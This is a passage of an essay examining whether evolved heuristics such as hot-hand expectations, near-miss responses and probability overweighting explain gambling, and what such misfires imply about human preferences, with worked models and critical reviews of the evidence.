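# Evolved heuristics that misfire in modern settings, and what they show about human preferences

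## What an evolved heuristic is, and what counts as a misfire

People have evolved many quick rules for judging and choosing, and some of these rules give poor results in conditions unlike those in which they arose. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about what such failures show. People may want the wrong things, something may keep them from getting what they want, or the failures may show very little about wants. Gambling is the leading example. Suppose a slot machine keeps, on average, ten cents of every dollar staked (a house edge of ten per cent). A woman who stakes a dollar five hundred times in an evening can expect to lose about fifty dollars. She has lost before, but she keeps playing. It isn't clear from this whether anything has gone wrong. She may misunderstand the odds, or an old habit of mind that was useful for finding fruit may keep her pressing the button.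 Or she may simply like playing enough to spend fifty dollars on an evening of it.

A *heuristic* is a decision rule that uses little information or computation and works well enough in suitable conditions. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, give the example of guessing which of two cities is larger by picking the one with the familiar name. When asked about San Diego and San Antonio, most German students get the answer right this way. American students know both names, so they can't use the rule and are more likely to get the answer wrong. A heuristic is *evolved* if people have it because natural selection spread it or the learning process behind it.

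The *selected function* of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait spread, such as finding food. A trait can have this function even if nobody wants the effect. A *preference* is a ranking of options, and it can differ depending on whether we infer it from a person's choices, her statements, or her careful reflection. A gambler may choose to keep playing tonight, say at breakfast that leaving would have been better, and on reflection might endorse either ranking. A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake. People usually care about a friend's company in this way, but they want money mostly as a means to other things.

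The *ancestral environment* is the set of past conditions under which selection shaped a trait. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define it as a statistical composite, not a specific place such as the savannah. The composite consists of the past conditions relevant to the trait, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they affected reproduction. It therefore differs between traits, such as the human eye and language.

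A *misfire* occurs when a rule runs as built but no longer produces the result that explains why it evolved. In an example from Tooby and Cosmides, children who grow up in close contact from infancy tend to feel no sexual interest in each other later. For most of the human past such children were usually relatives, so the rule reduced inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they too avoided one another as partners. The mechanism still worked, but early companionship was no longer a good sign of kinship. It is hard to say, though, that these adults made a mistake, since they did not want each other and did not pair off.

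Some traits have no selected function. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish adaptations, which selection built for some effect, from their by-products and from random variation. A by-product can do harm, but strictly speaking it cannot misfire, because it was never selected for an effect that it could stop producing.

### Why selection favours cheap rules

Gathering and processing information takes time. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) points out that an animal often cannot keep track of how likely its errors are or how much harm they do, and may not notice when it has made one. A built-in bias can also be faster than a calculation, use fewer resources, and be easier to build from mechanisms that already exist. Selection may produce such a bias even when a better design is possible, if every route to the better design passes through worse ones. A rule can spread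 this way without being right often, as long as its average benefit is greater than that of the alternatives available at the time.

A small calculation shows how often it can be wrong. Suppose that a cue (a rustle, a patch of colour) indicates with probability *p* that some benefit is there for the taking. Acting on the cue gains *B* if the benefit is there and costs *C* if it isn't, while doing nothing gains and costs zero. Acting pays if

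*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

so the threshold is

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 20 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. Suppose the cue was good one time in ten when the rule evolved. The rule then gained an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 per use, even though it failed nine times in ten. If conditions change so that the cue is good only one time in a hundred, the same rule loses an average of 0.79 per use (0.01 × 20 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.79). Someone following the rule might easily overlook the rise in its failure rate from 90 to 99 per cent, but that rise turns an average gain into an average loss. A single wasted effort is therefore not a misfire, because the rule produced many of them while it was working well.

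This reasoning belongs to *error management theory*, which holds that where two kinds of error had unequal costs over evolutionary history, selection favoured a bias toward the cheaper one. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, work it out for an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Their version asks how much evidence the animal should require before treating the object as a snake. Write *s* for "there is a snake", *e* for the evidence, and *v* for the effect on fitness (roughly, reproductive success) of a true positive, true negative, false positive or false negative. The best threshold is

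*p*(*e*|*s*) / *p*(*e*|not *s*) = [*p*(not *s*) / *p*(*s*)] × [(*v*TN − *v*FP) / (*v*TP − *v*FN)].

The left side is how much likelier the evidence is with a snake present than with a stick. If there are nine sticks for every snake, and the loss is 0 for a correct judgement, 1 for a needless retreat and 50 for a missed snake, the threshold is 9 × 1/50 = 0.18. The animal therefore does best to back away even when a stick is five times likelier than a snake to produce what it sees. At the threshold, the chance of a snake is about 2 per cent, which equals *C*/(*B* + *C*) when *B* = 50 and *C* = 1.

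Whether the animal should be jumpy depends on how much harm each error does. If missing a snake does no more harm than a needless retreat, the threshold rises to 9 and the animal should ignore most snake-like things. Haselton and Nettle run a similar calculation for a woman judging whether a man will stay after she has mated with him. They suppose that 40 per cent of men desert, that wrongly turning down a faithful man does 5 units of harm, and that desertion does 30. She should then wait for evidence that is at least four times as likely to come from a man who will stay as from one who will desert.

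People can act in a biased way without holding biased beliefs. A walker might correctly judge that the object has a 2 per cent chance of being a snake and step back anyway, or she might perceive it as a snake. McKay and Efferson argue that only the second possibility makes error management theory new, because caution is already the best choice under ordinary decision theory when one error is sufficiently worse than the other. The distinctive claim is that the caution can rest on beliefs that depart systematically from what the evidence supports. This requires the further assumption that something limits people's capacity for accurate belief.

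### Three ways for a behaviour to fail

Knowing why a trait exists is not enough to know what its owner is trying to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) builds on a line he credits to Tooby and Cosmides: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." People act on tastes, fears and rules, not on a goal of multiplying their genes. Those tastes, fears and rules once had that effect, and may or may not have it now.

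Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat. When calories were scarce, people who liked sugar ate better and left more descendants. Their descendants have the same taste buds but live among cheap chocolate. In his account, wanting chocolate now leads to eating it, gaining weight, getting fewer dates and having fewer children, the opposite of the pattern that produced the taste. He doesn't judge chocolate good or bad on this basis. He likes it, wishes it did less harm, and would be content with a change to either the chocolate or his own biochemistry.

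A behaviour can therefore fail by its selected function, by the person's own aim, or by a formal standard such as expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed). Suppose a man loves pudding, knows that it makes him gain weight, and accepts this. If the weight leads to him having fewer children, his taste for pudding fails only by its selected function. If he has also chosen to diet, eating the pudding fails by his own aim as well. If he is stranded on a mountain with one chocolate bar, his taste for sweet food serves its selected function. Now suppose he pays a dollar at a fair for a one-in-ten chance of winning a chocolate bar worth two dollars. The ticket's expected monetary value is twenty cents, so it is a bad purchase by that standard, but if he wanted a little suspense, it met his own aim.

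Writers blur these distinctions when they use "irrational" for failure by any of the three. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, separate biological from economic rationality for that reason. Haselton and colleagues call the human mind "adaptively rational", meaning well designed for problems that ancestors faced repeatedly. They grant that people today may care more about accuracy, happiness or financial return, but deny that falling short of these shows the mind is badly designed. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in social judgment*, likewise argue that a demonstrated bias is not necessarily a flaw. This seems right as a claim about design, but a well-designed rule can still lose someone a lot of money.

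The slot-machine player loses an average of ten cents on every dollar she bets, so she fails by the standard of expected monetary value. Whether she also fails by her own standard depends on what she is playing for. To judge whether an evolved heuristic has failed at the function it was selected for, we would need to know which heuristic, if any, keeps her playing.

### Where the fault could lie

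If something is wrong with her play, the fault might be a belief. She might think that a win is due after so many losses, or that her luck will continue after two wins (psychologists call this second idea the hot-hand expectation). If she is convinced otherwise, she should lose interest. The fault might instead be in her decision procedure, the way she gets from what she knows and wants to what she does. In that case, she can recite the odds, but she decides one spin at a time and never adds up her results for the evening.

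Another possible explanation is her motivation. She may feel a strong pull to press the button while getting little pleasure from it and wishing the pull would go away. Or the explanation may lie in what she values for its own sake. She may care about the thrill, understand what she gives up for it, and accept that. In that case there is a fault only if caring about such a thing can itself be a mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

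All four gamblers press the same button at the same rate, and one person may combine several of the faults. They differ in how they would respond to a change. Seeing accurate odds should change how the woman with the false belief gambles, but not how the thrill-seeker does. A running total on the screen might help the one who never keeps a tally, but the reluctant one already knows what it would show.

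### Testing claims about the past

Every claim that a rule is misfiring implies that the rule was once beneficial, and nobody can go back to check. In the snake example, Haselton and Nettle acknowledge that nine sticks to a snake is an arbitrary figure. They are right that the direction of the result holds for other figures. But a theorist who already knows which bias people show can usually explain it by choosing suitable assumptions about how much each error harmed our ancestors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "Untestability and Story Telling" among the objections to the field.

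Tooby and Cosmides reply that the present is the outcome of past causes and so is full of evidence about them. This shows that evidence could exist, but each claim still needs evidence of its own. One kind is what they call special design, a fit between a trait and a past problem that is too close to be luck. For example, listeners judge a tone of rising loudness, as from something approaching, to be changing faster than an equivalent falling tone. The effect disappears with broadband noise (a hiss spread across many frequencies), and Haselton and colleagues read this as a sign of tuning to sounds that mostly come from living things. If people were just bad at judging loudness in general, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to disappear with noise.

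Another way to test an adaptive explanation of a bias is to predict where the bias should be strong or weak. Fawcett and colleagues, who build evolutionary models of animal choice, warn that finding one adaptive explanation does not exclude others. A bias may also persist because it does too little harm for selection to remove it, or because nothing better is possible with the animal's nervous system. They suggest comparing species. For example, some biases should be stronger in animals that eat fruit or nectar, which occur in short-lived clumps, than in grazers. Existing comparisons are suggestive but hard to interpret. Honeybees and starlings respond to a reward differently depending on whether the previous one was better or worse, while goldfish and pigeons do not, but this could reflect either their ecology or just their ancestry. A cleaner test would be to breed fruit flies or worms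 under different patterns of environmental change and see which biases evolve.

Comparing species is less useful for studying abilities that only humans have. Atran, in *Adaptationism for Human Cognition*, thinks the search for task-specific adaptations works best where there is evidence of homology, meaning that several species inherited a trait from a common ancestor. Learning is another rival explanation, since a habit learned in childhood from modern surroundings can look just like an evolved one in an adult. To show that a gambling habit is an evolved misfire, then, a researcher needs evidence that the rule behind it helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, and separate evidence that gamblers are following the same rule at the machine.

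Even with both kinds of evidence, people could still take four positions on what it shows about the woman at the slot machine. The first is that her values are sound, but a mechanism that should serve them is making errors. The second is that she plays because she wants to, and the lost money is the price. Defenders of the heuristic take the third position, that the rule is a good one and her critics are judging it by the wrong standard. The fourth and most unsettling is that her values, including both her love of the thrill and her wish to keep her money, are themselves evolved rules of thumb, which leaves no firm line between the mechanism and what it is supposed to serve.

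## How gambling sets off evolved rules, and how strong the evidence is

The most-studied candidate for an evolved rule behind gambling is the hot-hand expectation, the idea that a streak will continue. The proposed explanation is that it helped our ancestors forage. Fruit, game and water tend to come in clumps, so a forager who has just found some has reason to keep looking nearby. Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist who has tested the idea on monkeys, said in a University of Rochester release that if you find a beetle under a log, there are probably others in similar places close by.

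### Streaks and clumped food

Psychologists describe such patterns with an *alternation probability*, the chance that an outcome differs from the one before it. Suppose half the trees in a forest have fruit. If the alternation probability is 0.5, knowing whether one tree has fruit doesn't help a forager predict the next. At 0.3, the fruit is in clumps, and a forager who always guesses that the next tree will be like the last is right 70 per cent of the time. At 0.7, the same forager is right only 30 per cent of the time.

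Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd, in *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, point out that guessing "same again" is as accurate as any other strategy when a sequence is random, because every strategy is then right half the time. It does better than chance when outcomes clump and worse only when they alternate, so whether it is a good default depends on how often each pattern occurs. Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues, in *Hot hand thinking in children*, describe an earlier survey of 15 resources, including geese, cows, café seats and parking spots. Clumps were common, random patterns much less so, and evenly spread ones very rare. The survey covered present-day resources, but plants and animals presumably clumped in the past for the same reasons, such as mating and feeding in groups.

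In 2009 Andreas Wilke and the anthropologist Clark Barrett used a computer game to test whether people expect resources to come in clumps. Players predicted whether they would find fruit, a bird's nest or a parking space at the next spot, or how the next coin would land. The program generated every sequence at random. The players were American students and Shuar, who hunt, forage and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Science News' *In the Zone* reports 32 students and 32 Shuar, with 100 trials each. Both groups guessed as if the resources came in clumps, most strongly for natural resources.

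Accounts differ on whether the American students expected streaks in coin tosses. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that they did not, while the social psychologist Brett Pelham, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that they did, though less than for fruit. According to Pelham, the Shuar expected streaks in coins and fruit equally. Wilke and Barrett concluded that people expect clumps by default and that experience with coins weakens this expectation. The results fit this, but they would also fit if both groups had learned to expect clumps, the Shuar adults from a lifetime of looking for food and the students from looking for parking spaces.

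Testing another species removes human culture as an explanation. In *Hot-hand bias in rhesus monkeys*, Blanchard, Wilke and Hayden (2014) had three monkeys choose left or right for a reward. Depending on the condition, the correct side tended to repeat, tended to alternate, or was random. The monkeys did better when it tended to repeat than when it tended to alternate. According to the University of Rochester release, they also chose as if they expected streaks in the random sequences, and continued to do so over weeks of play and an average of 1,244 trials per condition.

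Three monkeys is a small sample, though, and an animal that learns to repeat whatever was last rewarded would behave in much the same way. *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases* reports that rats that had just gambled and won were also more likely to gamble again, even though each outcome was independent of the last. If rats, monkeys and people all do this, the tendency may well be old, but it may also be too general to count as a rule for finding fruit.

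An evolved default might also show up early in life. Wilke and colleagues (2025) tested 346 children aged three to ten in the United States and Germany. Each child helped a cartoon rabbit guess which of 40 spots had a carrot. Half the spots had one, in random order. On average the children guessed as if the outcomes alternated 44 per cent of the time, so they expected slightly more streaks than there were. The expectation was strongest in five- to seven-year-olds, whose average was about 40 per cent. Children of eight and over did not show it over the whole sequence, but began to in the second half. A group of 85 adults, who averaged 52 per cent, did not show it.

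The researchers read this as an evolved default that weakens with age, but the pattern only partly fits. Three-year-olds showed a weaker expectation (47 per cent) than six-year-olds (39 per cent), which is odd if children start with it and then unlearn it. Most gamblers are also adults, who didn't show it in this task. The effect was larger in a second task, where the researchers asked children to tap where 50 raindrops would land. Most children made clumps, and none spread the drops more evenly than chance would. Some of the clumping may just come from small children tapping near their last tap, since the researchers allow that motor skill may explain part of the improvement with age.

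Random sequences are a weak test, because a player loses nothing by having a wrong idea about them. Scheibehenne and colleagues therefore set up a test in which a wrong idea led to worse bets. They showed 238 students two simulated slot machines, told them that one was faulty and followed a pattern, and had them choose 208 times which one to bet on. Students chose the faulty machine 70 per cent of the time when it tended to repeat itself, but only 47 per cent of the time when it tended to alternate. They favoured a machine that alternated 80 per cent of the time, but when it alternated 60 or 70 per cent of the time they preferred the random one, which was the worse bet.

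An unbiased student should find either pattern equally easy to learn, so this asymmetry is probably the best evidence that people come to such games expecting streaks. It also showed in how the students bet. On the machine that alternated 60 per cent of the time, the profitable strategy was to switch symbols after a win and stay after a loss, but only 39 per cent of their choices followed it.

### Casino gamblers and the alternating machine

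Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues (2014), in *Illusionary pattern detection in habitual gamblers*, gave a version of this task to 92 experienced gamblers recruited through the Akwesasne Mohawk Casino and 72 people from the surrounding area who gambled little. The groups were similar in sex, age and education. On a standard questionnaire, 26 of the casino group scored in the range for a serious gambling disorder.

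Each person made 21 practice predictions on each machine and then 229 predictions on whichever machine they liked. Both machines showed each of two symbols half the time, but one was random and the other switched symbols 70 per cent of the time. A correct prediction earned 10 cents, though only a few people, chosen at random, received their winnings in cash. The expected earnings were as follows.

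| Way of betting | Chance of being right | Expected earnings over 229 bets |
|---|---|---|
| On alternation, at the alternating machine | 70% | $16.03 |
| In any way, at the random machine | 50% | $11.45 |
| On repetition, at the alternating machine | 30% | $6.87 |

Wilke and colleagues predicted that gamblers would prefer the random machine because they would see streaks in it. But a gambler who bets on repetition earns $4.58 more at the random machine than at the alternating one, so she may prefer it just because she wins more often there. The researchers grant that something other than seeing streaks could explain the preference, though they think streaks are the most likely explanation.

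Across all 164 people, the two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = .185, where the usual threshold is .05), and neither group clearly preferred one machine. The researchers then noticed that 16 gamblers and 5 controls had never used one of the machines after the practice rounds, and excluded them. The remaining gamblers bet on the random machine 123 times on average and on the alternating machine 106 times, a significant preference (*p* = .030). The remaining controls averaged 112 and 117 bets, respectively, which was not a significant difference. These separate results do not show that the groups differ, and the direct comparison between them was still only marginal (*p* = .064).

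The researchers decided on these exclusions after looking at the data, and they removed 17 per cent of the gamblers but only 7 per cent of the controls. The controls also made only 11 more bets on the alternating machine than the gamblers did, a difference that would be worth 22 cents to someone who always bet on alternation.

The study's other results support the same conclusion, but no more strongly. The more often people gambled, the less they chose the alternating machine, with a correlation of −.17, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. People with more serious gambling problems bet slightly more on the random machine (122 times, against 115 for people with no problem), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A more interesting result is that, once they had picked a machine, gamblers tended to keep the same bet after a win and switch it after a loss on both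 machines, while controls did so only on the random one, where it does no harm.

Even if expecting streaks were firmly linked to gambling, the house edge would still be the reason gamblers lose. It takes the same share of the woman's stakes whether she expects streaks, reversals or nothing in particular. But expecting a streak may keep her playing. If two wins in a row persuade her to play another hundred spins at a dollar each, she can expect to lose another $10.

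Gamblers also often expect a streak to end, as when someone thinks a win is due after ten losses. Psychologists call this the *gambler's fallacy*, and a default expectation of clumps doesn't obviously predict it. Ayton and Fischer, in *The hot hand fallacy and the gambler's fallacy*, propose that the two expectations come from different kinds of experience. People watching human performance see good and bad spells, and learn to expect streaks. Natural events, in their view, are more like drawing balls from a bag without putting them back, so each occurrence of an event makes another less likely. This is nearly the opposite of Wilke and Barrett's account, in which people expect streaks because of how things occur in nature. Both could be right at different scales, since berries may be clumped across a forest and still run out on a single bush.

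Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, propose instead that people reason from their beliefs about what is producing the sequence. They showed people outcomes from a random device, a person pursuing a goal and a financial market, and varied what people believed about the underlying odds. On this account, the woman's expectation after two wins depends on how she thinks a slot machine works, so an evolved rule would explain less of it. Her stated expectation may also be a poor guide to how she bets. In the roulette experiments of *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, losing streaks affected people's confidence and their bets differently.

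### The correction to the basketball study

The term "hot hand" comes from basketball, where belief in it was for thirty years the standard example of people seeing streaks that aren't there. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported no evidence that players were more likely to score after a run of hits, although players and fans were sure that they were. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found that the usual way of measuring streaks is biased against finding them.

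They explain the bias with three tosses of a fair coin. They look only at the tosses that come straight after a head and work out what share of those are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of those that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | none to count |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
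| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 1 |

The average share over the six sequences that have one is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, which is below 1/2 even though the tosses are independent. This happens because each sequence counts equally, however many of its tosses follow a head. HHH has two such tosses, both heads, but gets the same weight as THT, which has only one, a tail. Among all eight tosses that follow a head, four are heads, which is half.

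The bias is larger for longer streaks. If a player takes 100 shots and hits half of them at random, his expected share of hits on shots that follow five hits in a row is about 35 per cent. A player who makes 50 per cent of those shots has therefore done considerably better than chance predicts, even though he seems to show no hot hand. After correcting for the bias, Miller and Sanjurjo found significant evidence of streaks in the 1985 data and concluded that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion. They allow that fans may still believe in it too strongly.

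Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept that the bias exists but think the data are too limited to settle much. After they corrected for testing 26 shooters at once, only one shooter's results were inconsistent with chance. He made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. They found that the available shooting experiments are too small to detect a plausible amount of streakiness in most players. No one has measured how streaky people think players are in a way that can be compared directly with how streaky they really are.

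This doesn't help the woman at the slot machine, because her spins are independent by design, but it does affect the evolutionary argument. If skilled performance is streaky, people could have learned to expect streaks by watching one another, as Ayton and Fischer suggest, without a special rule for finding food. Miller and Sanjurjo mention that the coin example might also explain the gambler's fallacy, since someone who sees many short sequences and gives each the same weight will get the impression that heads tend to be followed by tails.

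### Near misses

When someone is learning to throw, a shot that narrowly misses is useful feedback because it shows that the last adjustment was good. A learning process that treats near success as encouraging would have helped people acquire skills. On a slot machine, two cherries and a lemon look like near success but don't help predict the next spin. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that such results might keep people playing anyway, because the sight of cherries has so often come with a win that it becomes rewarding in itself.

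In a 2009 brain imaging study, Luke Clark and colleagues reported that near misses activate some of the brain regions that respond to wins, and that they can make people keener to play. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) accept that near misses affect feelings, heart rate and brain activity, but they object that such studies, including Clark's, did not directly test whether people then gambled more.

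The studies that measured play give mixed results. In one of the most cited, people practised on a simulated machine that produced near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins. The experimenters then stopped all wins and near misses and counted how many more spins people played. The 30 per cent group lasted longest, with an average of 10.3 spins, compared with 5.9 for the 15 per cent group and 6.7 for the 45 per cent group, but individuals varied so much that a few persistent players could have produced the result. In another well-known experiment, a near miss came before every win, so a player who saw one had a 75 per cent chance of winning on the next spin. Those odds would encourage anybody, but real slot machines don't offer them after a near miss. Records of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino showed no sign that near misses kept them playing.

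In their own tests, Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons to peck for food while three circles lit up from left to right like the reels of a slot machine. Three red circles meant food. The researchers then stopped the food and replaced the wins with near misses (only the first two circles red) or far misses (only the last two red). The pigeons pecked 613 times on average with near misses and 784 times with far misses. In a second version, where the losing circles turned blue, they averaged 678 pecks with near misses and 573 with far misses. With eight birds in each version, neither difference was significant.

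They also tried the task with students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents one time in five. After 300 plays the wins stopped, and the 178 students who were still playing carried on for about as long with near misses as with far misses (*p* = .148). One reason for caution is that the game had until then paid out an average of 8 cents for every 5 cents staked, so the students had learned to play on a machine that made them money.

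A third experiment raises doubts about the method. Pisklak and colleagues taught pigeons that a light meant food, and the birds began to respond to the light, which showed that they had learned the connection. But when the food stopped, seeing the light did not make the pigeons peck for longer. If the method cannot detect the effect of a signal that did predict food, it may well fail to detect the effect of a near miss. The null results are therefore weak evidence against Skinner's idea, and positive results from the same method are also hard to interpret.

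### News that comes early

Pisklak and colleagues cite two studies in which pigeons consistently preferred options without near misses. One possible reason is that a near miss delays bad news. A player who sees two cherries has to wait for the last reel to learn that she has lost, whereas she would have known immediately if the first reel had shown a lemon.

Pigeons and starlings will give up a lot of food to learn sooner whether food is coming. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall published an experiment in 2010 in which pigeons chose between two options. One gave food 20 per cent of the time, and a coloured light showed immediately whether food was coming. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time, but its lights didn't show whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred the first option, even though they had to wait out the delay in either case and couldn't use the information. Marco Vasconcelos,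 Tiago Monteiro and Alex Kacelnik found a similar preference in starlings in 2015.

A bird in the wild could use early news that no food is coming, because it could leave. Suppose food takes ten seconds to arrive, and finding another opportunity takes one second. A bird that must always wait gets about 1.1 items a minute from the 20 per cent option (0.2 items every 11 seconds) and 2.7 from the 50 per cent option. If the bird can leave as soon as it sees the bad light, it spends an average of three seconds on each try at the 20 per cent option and gets 4 items a minute. The 50 per cent option still yields 2.7, because the bird can't tell early whether food is coming. With these numbers, the option with early news is better if finding a new opportunity takes less than about 3.3 seconds.

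The starling researchers suggest that birds evolved to choose as if they could always leave, so the time that follows bad news hardly affects their preferences. This would explain why the starlings lost their preference when the news came only just before the outcome, since leaving then would save almost no time. Like the birds' preferred option, a slot machine reveals most losses quickly, although the player has already paid. So far this is only an analogy, but if people share the birds' mechanism, they might judge a machine mostly by its wins and give too little weight to losing spins that are over in seconds.

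### Long odds

People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, even when they know the exact probabilities. The American Economic Association's *Can it be rational to overweight very unlikely events?* (2016) describes a model by the economists Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart in which natural selection would favour this tendency. In the model, one part of the brain estimates how likely an outcome is and another part weighs up the decision, but errors enter the estimate as it passes from one to the other.

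Such errors matter most when few gambles are worth taking. Suppose an early human is offered a hundred gambles, of which five are good, and she misjudges one gamble in ten. On average, she will approve 4.5 good gambles and 9.5 bad ones. About two thirds of the gambles she approves are therefore bad, so she would do well to be more cautious. But if she refused every gamble, she would lose out to people who recognise a good risk.

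In the model, it is better for the first part of the brain to pass on a less extreme probability than the facts support. It might pass on a 1 per cent chance as about 10 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance as about 90 per cent. A small error in the signal is then less likely to make an outcome seem impossible or certain. Where dangers are common and large prizes are rare, this also makes most gambles less tempting. A hunter who treats a 1 per cent risk of death as 10 per cent will usually stay with the group.

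A lottery combines a tiny chance with an enormous prize, which Steiner and Stewart think was much rarer in prehistory. Suppose a $1 ticket gives a one-in-a-million chance of winning $500,000, so it is worth 50 cents on average. If the distortion that kept the hunter at home leads the buyer to treat the chance as one in a hundred thousand, the ticket seems worth $5.

The model shows that selection could have produced this weighting, but not that it did. Steiner and Stewart argue that the bias probably serves a purpose, because they see no obvious obstacle to evolution removing it. But Fawcett and colleagues warn that a nearly harmless bias could survive without a purpose. Monkeys also overweight small chances, which suggests that the tendency is old. In both monkeys and people, however, the pattern varies with feedback, learning and attention, so circumstances may explain it as much as a built-in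 distortion does.

### Which mechanism has the best support

None of these mechanisms has strong evidence both that the rule evolved and that gamblers follow it. The hot-hand expectation has the best support. People in two very different societies show it, monkeys behave similarly, and students stick to it even when it costs them winnings. The evidence that it leads people to gamble is much weaker.

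Overweighting of small probabilities ranks second. People clearly do it, and it helps explain the appeal of a lottery ticket, but the case that natural selection favoured it is mostly theoretical. The birds' preference for early news has a better-tested evolutionary explanation, but it ranks third because little evidence yet links it to people in casinos. Near misses rank last because it is still uncertain whether they make anyone play longer.

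The study by Wilke and colleagues compared people who already gambled with people who mostly didn't, so it can't show whether expecting streaks leads people to gamble or whether people learn to expect streaks from years of gambling. A better test would measure the hot-hand expectation in people who have never gambled and then see which of them start gambling. Wilke and colleagues suggest that a version of their slot-machine task could be useful with young adults who have no gambling history.

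## The view that the mechanism errs and the values are sound

Suppose a woman spends her evenings at a slot machine, although she expects to lose and stopped enjoying the game some time ago. She may want to pay the rent, have some savings and enjoy herself, just as a neighbour who never gambles does. Another hour at the machine gives her none of this. On the view that the mechanism errs, her wants are sound, but some process between them and her actions is producing choices that don't serve them.

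On this view, a choice produced by a misfiring heuristic is poor evidence of what a person values, just as the place where a car stops after its brakes fail is poor evidence of where the driver meant to park. But economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, so anyone who holds this view needs an independent reason to set some choices aside.

This view is easiest to accept when the error is a false belief. A player who always bets on repetition at a machine that usually alternates will win less on average than she could, but nobody would conclude that she wants less money. A player who knows the odds and plays anyway is a harder case. To explain her behavior, the view requires a process that can override what a person wants even when her beliefs are correct. The most detailed account of such a process comes from work on drug addiction.

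### The hot state and the cold state

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, model a drug user who is in one of two states, cold or hot. In the cold state she weighs her options and looks ahead. In the hot state she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Cues she has come to associate with the drug, such as a place where she used to take it, can move her from the cold state to the hot one.

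*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), an earlier version of the model, explains the hot state as a failure of attention. Someone who smells a barbecue feels hungry and starts thinking about how to get food. This shortcut is normally useful because it directs attention to a promising option. In an addict, a similar shortcut directs attention to the drug and the high, and she doesn't properly consider anything else.

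The user begins each period in the cold state and chooses how to spend it. She can go where there are many cues, avoid them at some cost, or enter rehabilitation, where she can't use the drug at all. She also decides whether to take the drug if she stays cold. Her level of addiction, *s*, goes up by one when she uses and down by one when she doesn't, within limits. The chance that a cue will put her in the hot state, *p*(*s*, *a*), depends on this level and on her chosen activity, *a*. It is zero for someone who has never used the drug, and it rises with past use and with exposure to cues. In slightly simplified form, her expected welfare is

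*V*(*s*) = max { *u*(*s*, *a*) + *σb*(*s*, *a*) + *δ*[*σV*(*s* + 1) + (1 − *σ*)*V*(*s* − 1)] },

where she picks the activity and the plan that give the highest total. Here *u* is her well-being in the period apart from the drug, *b* is the immediate benefit of taking it, and *δ* is the weight she gives to the next period. The probability that she takes the drug is *σ*. It equals 1 if she plans to take it and *p*(*s*, *a*) if she plans not to.

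Bernheim and Rangel built the model for drug use, but it is easy to apply to a gambler. Suppose the woman's usual way home passes a casino, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the lights and noise will put her in the hot state. If they do, she plays her five hundred spins, loses $50 on average, and gets enjoyment she values at $15. A longer route takes extra time that she values at $5 and cuts the chance to 10 per cent. If we ignore later evenings, her options are as follows.

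| Plan made in the cold state | Chance that she gambles | Expected net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the casino and play | 100% | $35.00 |
| Walk past and try not to play | 40% | $14.00 |
| Take the longer route | 10% | $8.50 |

She takes the longer route and still gambles one evening in ten. The detour costs her $5 and cuts her chance of playing by 30 percentage points, so it makes sense only if a gambling evening leaves her worse off by at least $16.67 ($5 divided by 0.30). Counting later evenings would make the detour more attractive, because each evening of play makes the next one more likely. Someone who saw only an evening when she gambled might instead conclude that she values the play at $50 or more.

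The model uses the cold state's preferences to measure her welfare because it contains no others. The hot state enters the equation only through *σ*, the chance that she takes the drug. In that state she would play whether the evening cost her $50 or $500, so her playing doesn't show what the evening is worth to her. Her welfare still includes the $15 of enjoyment she gets from hot play. Not all gambling is a mistake in the model. If she valued an evening's play at $60, she might well plan it in the cold state, and going would increase her welfare as the model defines it.

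The distinction affects policy. Suppose the government takes an extra two cents of every dollar staked, raising her average loss on a gambling evening to $60. She already takes the longer route, and in the hot state she ignores the price, so she gambles as often as before and pays an extra $1 a night on average. Bernheim and Rangel show that taxes on addictive goods can do harm for this reason, even when people consume too much of them.

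All of this depends on the assumption that the hot state involves no preferences. The economist George Loewenstein has proposed simple models in which a person in a hot state acts on a different utility function, which comes closer to saying that she wants different things for a while. Both kinds of model could fit the same evenings at the casino, so choosing between them takes other evidence. (Whether a fuller record of her choices could ever be enough is a separate problem.)

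### The evidence from addicts

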